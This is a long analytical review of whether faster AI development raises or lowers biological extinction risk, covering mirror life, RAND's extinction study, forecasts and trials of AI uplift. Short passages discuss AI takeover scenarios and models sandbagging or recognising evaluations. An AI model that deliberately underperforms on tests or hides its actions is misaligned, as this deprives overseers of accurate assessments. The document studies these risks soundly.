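The table also leaves out the essay's best reason for worrying about speed. It uses a fixed risk per discovery, but a discovery is more dangerous if it arrives before inspectors are in place. If compression leaves society less prepared for each discovery, it raises the risk per discovery as well as the risk per year, and so raises the total risk. Premise 5 therefore matters much more than the essay's short treatment of it suggests. If oversight and defence sped up as much as biology did, society would be no less prepared,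 and the higher yearly risk would only mean facing the same total risk over a shorter period.

### Short and long transition periods

The shorter the transition period, the less biological risk accumulates. At 0.2% a year, for example, a two-year transition would add about 0.4% to the risk of extinction, and a twenty-year transition would add about 3.9%.

But a short period also leaves people little time to solve the alignment problem or to steer AI while they still can. In the essay's words, "AI-enhanced biorisk is lowest in the worlds where AI takeover risk is highest." A slow takeoff gives researchers longer to work on alignment, but people also spend longer with AI that speeds up dangerous science and can't prevent a plague.

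The essay points out that people who think an AI takeover is unlikely tend to expect a slow takeoff. If they dismiss the danger of takeover because progress will be gradual, they can't consistently expect AI to solve the biological problem soon after it appears.

The trade-off is less rigid than the essay suggests, because the length of the transition period depends on both when it starts and when it ends. Suppose AI would begin to notably speed up biology in 2027 and become able to prevent a biological extinction in 2035. A policy that brought both dates forward by a year would still leave eight years of danger, with one less year to prepare. Faster AI development shortens the period only if it brings the end forward by more than the start. This is a further problem for the argument that speed protects people.

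A government could delay the start of the period of higher risk without changing when it ends, for instance by restricting the use of AI in the riskiest areas of biology while alignment research continued. It could also lower the yearly risk during that period by building defences. The essay's trade-off is real if people can choose only the general speed of AI development, but options like these would weaken it.

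### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing before turning to the risks of technology, starts from the more general claim that deep understanding of reality is inherently dual-use, giving people the power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons.

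In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) applies this to biology. He reasons that when people learn to control a system to improve results, they can very often use the same control to make the results worse. This supports premise 2 better than the essay's bare statement that it seems impossible to advance biology while staying ignorant of the dangerous parts. Nielsen admits that his reasoning is a heuristic. It doesn't fit nuclear weapons well, for example, because they depend on a chain reaction that starts abruptly, which a slight further adjustment would not produce. He regards it as an empirical question whether deeper understanding tends to do more good or more harm.

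Nielsen's main fear is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy and that could end humanity or, in a looser version, kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of such a recipe yet. Nielsen notes that his idea is more extreme than Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive and difficult technologies. Cost affects who poses the threat, since only a few governments could use a very expensive weapon, but anybody might use a cheap one.

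Large effects usually need large causes, so many people feel that destruction on that scale must be impossible with few resources. Nielsen's counterexample is fire, which one person can start for nothing. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost about $55 billion to fire. Fire shows that damage can be out of proportion to effort, but it is poor evidence about extinction because every fire so far has run out of fuel while most of the world was untouched.

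Nielsen also doubts that experts would see a recipe for ruin coming. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had believed inert reacted. The designers were excellent physicists, yet they missed a deadly possibility in a material they were working with. Nielsen points out that people found all the known threats at human speed, and that superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Many defences need the whole of society to coordinate, so they arrive only as fast as institutions can act, which is a reason to accept premise 5.

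Nielsen thinks it more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but couldn't threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he says, bioengineering had made "world-changing destruction" plausibly available to smaller actors with far fewer resources. Such destruction may fall far short of extinction, and Nielsen says he often uses "existential risk" as shorthand for events that would kill hundreds of millions or billions. His account is therefore stronger as an argument about catastrophe than about the death of every human.

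### Alignment as an accelerant

Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment work can make dangerous knowledge available sooner. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots far more polite, and Nielsen thinks it played a crucial part in the success of ChatGPT, which helped start an intense and very well-funded race to superintelligence. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because customers want a model that does as they ask, so companies will pay for it whether or not anybody is worried about extinction.

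Nielsen compares an aligned AI to a safe match. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and setting up ways to detect and respond to fires, rather than by making matches that couldn't burn houses down. Nielsen wants similar protections against dangerous technology, but fears that companies will provide too few of them because the benefits go to everyone and no single customer will pay for them. He says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, and that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

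The history is plausible, but it's hard to know how much difference the alignment work made. Companies had strong reasons to make chatbots usable and might have found another method a year or two later. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, also objects that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment is still only part of making superintelligence safe, and that companies will supply plenty of alignment anyway. His argument is therefore mostly about what one more researcher should work on, and it doesn't imply that the world would be safer with unaligned systems.

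Nielsen's point about the power of these systems matters more to the case for early superintelligence than his point about careers. People who want superintelligence soon usually specify that it must be aligned. If Nielsen is right, an aligned system would still uncover dangerous knowledge, and some of the people who had that knowledge would not share the system's goals.

### Objections to the premises

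**States may already be able to make a world-ending pathogen.** A commenter on the essay thinks they could do it for around $100 million, which is a guess from published research. If the commenter is right, premise 1 is false, and AI would matter mainly through direct help to terrorist groups. Models that refuse to give that help would then be more valuable than the essay allows.

The commenter's view also implies that delaying AI is riskier. If premise 1 is true, waiting adds almost no biological risk until science has advanced further. If states already have the ability, the world faces some risk every year, and an AI that could end that risk would be worth having sooner. General progress would still be dangerous, because what costs a government $100 million today might cost a small group very little after a few more decades of research.

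States that can already make biological weapons could still gain from AI. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity policy, told 80,000 Hours that people can engineer worse things than nature has produced. He is deeply concerned that AI could help even a state such as Russia build something worse than anything yet seen. Deterrence might keep a government from using such a weapon, but a government can find uses for a threat that it would be mad to carry out. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which Nielsen mentions, was meant to launch a nuclear strike even if the country's leaders were dead.

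**An aligned AI could decline dangerous research.** A reader of Nielsen's 2025 talk objected to premise 2 on the grounds that developers could align AI with a principle such as not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes seen such dangers early, as when physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction several years before anyone discovered fission. A superintelligence should be better than people at foreseeing them.

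Unlike refusing to help a terrorist, this would require the AI to turn down some honest scientists, and some of them would go elsewhere. Nielsen expects militaries and many companies to build models with fewer restrictions. Some of the companies would have good reasons, such as developing gene therapies, which use modified viruses to treat disease. Castle Bravo also shows the danger of relying on foresight, although a superintelligence might have predicted the lithium reaction.

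Still, Nielsen partly supports this objection. He thinks there are so many possible technologies that humanity will never invent most of them, so the ones it does invent depend on its ideas and institutions. If so, the essay's claim that people will eventually know how to build a weapon that kills everyone is too hasty. Premise 2 is still defensible if it claims only that useful biology is hard to separate from dangerous biology and that the separation may not last. Even a few years of separation could be valuable if people used them to build defences.

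Commenters on the essay object to premise 5 on the grounds that AI will also speed up the management of research. One says that every argument about extinction claims something bad advances faster than something good, and that such an extraordinary claim needs evidence. The same commenter adds that developers already assess their models for these risks before release.

Those assessments can test how a model directly helps a user, but not what biology as a whole will know in five years as a result of thousands of scientists using the model for harmless work. That general progress needs a broader response. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that humanity deals with problems as they arise, as it did when it protected the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol. He expects this to work well in the short term, but doubts it will work for sudden jumps in ability, which can surprise even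 experts. Admiral William Leahy, for example, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The essay doesn't estimate how far oversight would lag behind biology. Even if laws and treaties are bound to cause some lag, a one-year lag and a twenty-year lag lead to very different amounts of risk, so premise 5 needs evidence the most.

**The same argument would have counted against the internet.** Another commenter on the essay guesses that the internet has at least quadrupled the risk of a biological attack. The commenter says it exposes more people to extreme ideas, lets them pursue an obsession without having to face a librarian, helps them find others who share it, and gives them access to equipment and scientific papers. Yet hardly anyone thinks people in 1995 should have shut the internet down because it would speed up science.

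This objection is to what people might conclude from the five premises, not to the premises themselves. If the essay argued that people should stop any technology that speeds up biology, the internet would be a counterexample. The commenter suspects that this is the real aim, and that some people use biological risk as a convenient argument for stopping an AI industry they fear for other reasons. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true.

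The essay states a narrower conclusion, that hurrying AI is a bad way to reduce biological risk. It explicitly offers no well-informed view on whether biology research in general does more harm than good. Similarly, it would have been right to say in 1995 that preventing bioterrorism was not a good reason to hurry the internet, but that would not have been a reason to stop using email.

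## Whether a biological event could cause human extinction

The arguments for and against hurrying superintelligence both assume that a pathogen could kill every human. No disease has come close. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, but some people survived. Disease seldom wipes out other species either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Its author, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

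An engineered pathogen could be much worse than anything in this record, so the record can't settle whether a biological event could cause human extinction. It does show the obstacles such a pathogen would have to overcome.

### The obstacles

A rough formula gives the distance between a terrible pandemic and extinction:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

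| Share of people infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors out of 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 5.6 billion |
| 90% | 90% | 1.5 billion |
| 99% | 100% | 80 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 16,000 |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. To reach that point from 8 billion, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. Even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would leave 8 million people alive if one person in a thousand never caught it.

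Some people would never catch the pathogen because they live in isolated places. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A pathogen that lives only in humans dies out when it has nobody left to infect, so an isolated community only has to keep it out until then. An island of 10,000 that did so would still have all its farmers, nurses and mechanics, whereas if 800,000 people worldwide survived only because of their genes, a town of 10,000 would have about one survivor.

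Immunity varies too, because of both genes and past infections. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it, but Australia still has a great many rabbits. Resistant rabbits survived to breed, and within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to infect others.

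The milder strains show a trade-off between lethality and spread. A person who is bedridden within a day and dead within a week meets few people, so a very deadly disease tends to limit its own spread. This tendency is weak for diseases that spread before people feel ill. Untreated HIV, for example, kills nearly everyone who has it, but only after years in which they can pass it on.

People also change their behaviour when they are afraid. If each case would normally lead to three more and people cut their contacts by 70%, each case leads to 0.9 more and the outbreak shrinks. COVID-19 killed a small percentage of the people who caught it, and governments still closed schools and borders. A disease that killed half would frighten people far more. Some would still have to go to work, since a city can't last long without food, water and power. But remote farming communities could cut themselves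 off for much longer.

Finally, the survivors would have to fail to recover. A group of 5,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 300 years to reach 100,000. For most of that time, a bad harvest or a second epidemic could wipe them out, so a pandemic could lead to extinction without directly killing everyone. But if it left many separate groups, all of them would have to die out.

### How an attacker might overcome the obstacles

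People who take the risk seriously generally accept these obstacles but doubt that they would stop a deliberate attack, because a designer, unlike natural selection, could aim for lethality. This is a good reason to expect that the worst possible pathogen is worse than the worst natural one, but it isn't evidence that a pathogen could have every property that extinction requires. Changing one property of an organism often changes others, and nobody knows whether the full combination is biologically possible.

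An attacker might release several pathogens at once. If two diseases would each kill 99% of people on their own, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, only 0.01% of people, or 800,000, would survive both. But some people would survive both for the same reason, such as living on an island that closed its ports, so the second disease would kill much less than 99% of those who survived the first.

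A slow onset could let a disease spread widely before anybody reacted. *Extinction of the human species* describes two scenarios by Gopal and colleagues (2023). In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity, at first without causing symptoms. Both describe the collapse of civilisation, which requires much less than extinction. If a stealthy disease reached 95% of people before anyone noticed, 400 million would still be uninfected, and they would then know about the disease. A slow disease also gives doctors more time to find a treatment.

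ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction may be most plausible when one or more pathogens combine with other factors. This is more believable than a single pathogen causing extinction on its own, but it requires those other factors to occur too.

### Mirror life

Mirror life might avoid several of the obstacles at once. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at the same time, but scientists might eventually build one.

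In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

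Such an organism would not need to pass from person to person, so an island could close its ports and still find the bacterium in its soil a few years later. Changes in behaviour would protect people less, and so would ordinary variation in immunity if everyone lacked the same defence. Survivors might also lose their crops and livestock. Adamala and colleagues considered countermeasures very unlikely to be sufficient, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

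Their warning is credible partly because the group included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the authors had begun as sceptics. But they described their analysis as necessarily uncertain, and lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species would not imply that every human would die. They also thought that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least ten years away and would require large investments.

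"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that funders refuse to support attempts. It did not recommend new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting medicines.

The warning about mirror bacteria has been received broadly favourably, but most of the measures taken in response are voluntary. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Signatories at a 2025 biotechnology conference, the Spirit of Asilomar, stated that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to make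 it. UKRI, the British government's research funder, has only added mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on research that people might misuse. The scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

By February 2026 the major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed, because a rule against research that directly leads to mirror life seemed to him a simple request. Scientists disagree more about which related work to restrict. They also don't know how well mirror bacteria would evade immune systems. Some of the sugars that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species. Fady wants researchers to test how well mirror bacteria would evade immunity without making any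 mirror organism. An international meeting on mirror biology was scheduled for autumn 2026 at the National University of Singapore.

Mirror life gives some support to both sides of the debate about whether people can separate useful biology from dangerous biology. Scientists identified the danger years in advance and distinguished mirror molecules from mirror organisms, which counts against the claim that useful discoveries always bring dangerous ones with them. However, Ireland puts the arrival of mirror life 10 to 30 years away on current trends. If AI made all the relevant research ten times as fast, mirror life would arrive in one to three years, yet no ban was adopted in the first fourteen months after the warning.

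### RAND's study

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an attempt to work out in detail how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by looking for one in which an AI used pathogens, nuclear weapons or changes to the climate. They assessed whether an AI could succeed, but not how likely it was to try.

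Vermeer called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. His team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves. The team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an AI would need to go after the communities the pandemic had missed.

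The team also found that an AI could cause extinction by any route only if it had that objective, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep running without human support.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's team was "not able to determine" whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. This formal finding is less definite than "plausible threat" might suggest. The study is most useful for showing how much of the difficulty of causing extinction comes after the pandemic.

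A cult that released a pathogen would suffer from it like everyone else and could not search the world for survivors. An AI that controlled enough machines might be able to, but an AI that could hunt down the last humans without human help would already have more or less taken over the world. That danger comes from misaligned AI, and hurrying to build superintelligence is a poor protection against it. The biological risk that an aligned superintelligence would remove comes mostly from human attackers and accidents, which would be much less able to reach the last survivors.

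In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's method. It saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three kinds of weapon. It also pointed out that conquest rarely requires killing everyone. The Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction over any length of time. These are good objections to a reassuring conclusion about AI in general, but they don't show that it would be any easier for a person with a pathogen to kill everyone.

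### The estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His estimate for natural pandemics was 1 in 10,000. Both estimates include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

Ord reviewed the risks in early 2024 but didn't replace his estimates. He thought COVID-19 had exposed serious weaknesses in public health institutions, and that AI could give more people the ability to make dangerous pathogens. But vaccine development had been much faster than experts expected. He called the overall picture for pandemics mixed, and said his estimates were round numbers and none had changed much.

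The 2022 tournament asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) to estimate various risks and try to persuade each other. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts their answers on engineered pandemics into yearly extinction risks during the "time of perils", when people have the necessary biological abilities. The risk is 0.02286% a year based on the specialists' answers and 0.00016% based on the superforecasters'.

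Vasco Grilo, a critic of Ord's estimates, estimates far lower probabilities from the history of violence. He puts the yearly probability of extinction at about 6 × 10^-14 from war and 4 × 10^-15 from terrorist attacks. He offers these as priors, or starting estimates that other evidence could change.

| Estimate by | Date | Question | Method | Chance over a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
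| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | Personal judgement | 1 in 30 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from natural pandemics | Personal judgement | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | Group forecast | 1 in 44 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | Group forecast | About 1 in 6,000 |
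| Grilo | About 2024 | Extinction from war | Extrapolation from past wars | About 1 in 160 billion |
| Grilo | About 2024 | Extinction from terrorist attacks | Extrapolation from past attacks | About 1 in 2 trillion |

For the tournament and Grilo, the last column assumes that the yearly risk lasts a hundred years. That overstates what the tournament's participants expected this century, because Clancy assumes that the risk of extinction is zero until the time of perils begins. The estimates in the table also cover different events. Grilo's, for example, include war and terrorism of every kind but not laboratory accidents.

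David Thorstad mainly argues against the high estimates rather than for a particular low one. In his series *Exaggerating the risks*, he objects that Ord provides too little evidence for either of his pandemic estimates. He argues that past pandemics showed how resilient societies are, that the fossil record gives few examples of mammals dying out from disease, and that Ord doesn't explain in detail how he gets from risky laboratory research to his estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad also finds little support for the estimates of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of which are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists.

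### Why the estimates differ so much

The specialists' estimate of the yearly risk is about 143 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap comes from their estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic, which by Clancy's figures were 0.58% a year for the specialists and 0.08% for the superforecasters, a sevenfold difference. More of it comes from their estimates of the chance that such a pandemic would cause extinction, which were 3.9% and 0.2%, a twentyfold difference. They also had the least evidence on this second question.

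Grilo's numbers are lower still because he relies on base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. He fitted a curve to the shares of humanity killed by war in the deadliest years between 1400 and 2000, then extended it to the point where everyone dies. One critic replied that humans have existed for less than a million years and Earth has had only a few billion species, so history can hardly justify an estimate far below one in a billion per year. Grilo answered that nobody needs a longer record to know that no one will grow tall enough to reach the Sun, because the distribution of human heights already rules it out.

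The comparison works for height because the same biology produces every human body, but weapons change. A curve fitted in 1800 to deaths from swords and cannon would not have predicted the hydrogen bomb. Grilo's method is a good guide to the chance that ordinary war or terrorism kills everyone, but a poor guide to the risk from an ability that nobody has had yet.

Ord's approach allows for new abilities, but it depends on judgement at every step. Someone might give a 50% chance that extinction-level pathogens become possible this century, a 20% chance that somebody then releases one, and a 30% chance that it kills everyone. These multiply to 3%, close to Ord's figure. A more sceptical person might say 10%, 2% and 0.1%, which multiply to 0.0002%. The two results differ by a factor of 15,000, and no experiment could show which is right.

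*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that uncertainty of several orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after a lot of research. This uncertainty is lopsided because an estimate of 1 in 30 can't be a hundred times too low (the true risk would exceed 100%), but it could easily be a hundred or ten thousand times too high.

A careful person need not choose the lowest number. Someone who is 90% sure that extinction by pathogen is practically impossible, but gives a 10% chance that Ord is right, should put the risk at about 1 in 300. To reach one in a trillion, they would have to be almost completely certain that Ord's kind of reasoning is wrong. Grilo replies that a model should get less weight if its predictions are implausible. That is true, but he would need extraordinary confidence to reduce the weight that far. The range between the two tournament groups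 is a more useful basis for decisions than his figures, though the true risk may lie outside it.

### If extinction is nearly impossible

A very low extinction risk weakens both the argument for speeding up AI and the argument for slowing it down. If an aligned superintelligence would remove the risk entirely, a ten-year delay would add about 0.23 percentage points of extinction risk at the specialists' rate and 0.0016 points at the superforecasters'. If AI instead made the danger ten times as great for ten years, the total risk over that period would be about 2.3% at the specialists' rate and 0.016% at the superforecasters'.

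In both forecasts, a catastrophe that leaves survivors is much more likely than extinction. The specialists' figures imply that about 1 in 25 engineered pandemics that kill more than 80 million people would cause extinction, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 1 in 500.

Whether extinction or lesser engineered pandemics matter more depends partly on whose lives one counts. If only people alive today count, the superforecasters' rates imply an average of about 13,000 deaths a year from extinction and at least 64,000 from lesser engineered pandemics. The specialists' rates imply about 1.8 million from extinction and at least 450,000 from lesser pandemics. Someone who gives full weight to future generations, as Parfit did, will worry most about extinction on either set of rates, unless the risk is vanishingly small.

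For everyone else, low extinction estimates shift the debate to catastrophe and collapse, which changes what protection has to achieve. A few isolated, well-supplied communities might be enough to prevent extinction by an ordinary pathogen, and they would not need a superintelligence's help. Preventing a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions means protecting people in crowded cities, who cannot close their ports and wait.

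## What has been measured about AI, biological research and misuse

Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ by factors of thousands or more, but researchers have begun to measure some of the things these estimates depend on. They have mostly measured how much AI directly helps individual users, and have done little to measure how much it speeds up biology in general. Each result applies only to the models tested, and models improve fast. For example, a trial from the summer of 2025 used systems that were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

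### Tests of knowledge

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These questions are about why an experiment has gone wrong, which scientists learn to work out largely through time in a laboratory. The result is therefore better evidence of practical knowledge than a high score on a textbook exam would be.

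SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests some of OpenAI's models before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, rated that model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks with OpenAI's content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the flagship model that OpenAI released in November. That model was also highly capable but showed no distinct jump in ability, with scores up on some tests and down on others.

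Flat scores may mean that progress in biology has slowed, or that the tests have become too easy to measure it, since a model that already beats nearly all experts has little room to improve its score. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. He worries about sandbagging, though he has no evidence that it happened in the biology tests.

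Refusals can also lower a model's score. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in what it may answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that GPT-Rosalind-6 knew much more biology.

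Even a perfect score would show only what a model can tell someone who asks the right question. Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether they can do the work with that information.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without their usual automated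 safety filters.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of participants who completed the three core tasks.

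Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of people managed with it and 55.3% without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

Hong and colleagues then ran an analysis they had not planned, pooling the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). The model gave an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

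The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but hardly any against a moderate one.

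### Why the trial does not settle the question for later models

Whether newer models would help novices more depends on what held the participants back. A lack of manual skill was probably part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can describe it. If manual skill is the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot may not help much.

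But the models also often suggested the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. They concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. A model that made fewer mistakes would remove some of the other barriers, which is a reason to expect more uplift from the models of 2026.

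People may also become better at using AI. The participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least, so more practice might help less than expected.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because it provided a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one process. The researchers warn that a novice who did well could not necessarily have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

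The trial gave no sign that small improvements on individual tasks add up across several tasks. For the three core tasks together, the pooled model estimated a 1.3-fold improvement, slightly less than for a single typical task. In theory, though, small improvements could add up over a long project. A person with a 50% chance of success at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about six times in a thousand at 60% per step.

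There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026, so nobody can yet say whether those models would leave the 5.2% roughly unchanged or multiply it several times.

### Other trials with people

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of how far AI helps people with tasks relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several of them show how much the result depends on the task:

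| Year | Participants | Design | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 15 teams | Randomised exercise, AI and web against web alone | Not named | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Pilot in a laboratory | Not named | Better results with AI, but too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
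| 2026 | 153 novices | Biology tasks in a laboratory | Mid-2025 models | No significant uplift on the main measure |

The comparison also includes a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised performance 2.53-fold and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised it 1.70-fold.

The last two studies in the table used models of about the same generation but got very different results, so the increase from no uplift in 2024 to fourfold in 2026 is not clear evidence of a trend. The difference between the two studies probably comes from their tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That explanation fits what the laboratory participants reported, although the two results are not directly comparable, because one measures the accuracy of answers and the other the completion of experiments.

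If so, manual work is currently a safeguard that would weaken if machines did more of it. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they had deliberately recruited beginners. The trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people most likely to turn AI's help into a working result.

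### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could substitute for rare human expertise in making novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and classifies Mythos 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same way.

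Anthropic's use of CB-1 is more a precaution than a finding. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes that threshold, so it assumes that its best ones do and adds safeguards to match. OpenAI did much the same in 2025 when it applied its High level to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. These classifications are decisions about how careful to be, so they don't contradict the laboratory trial, which tried to measure an effect.

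To test whether a model could help develop novel weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who try to get dangerous help from it. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made mistakes that people outside the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists.

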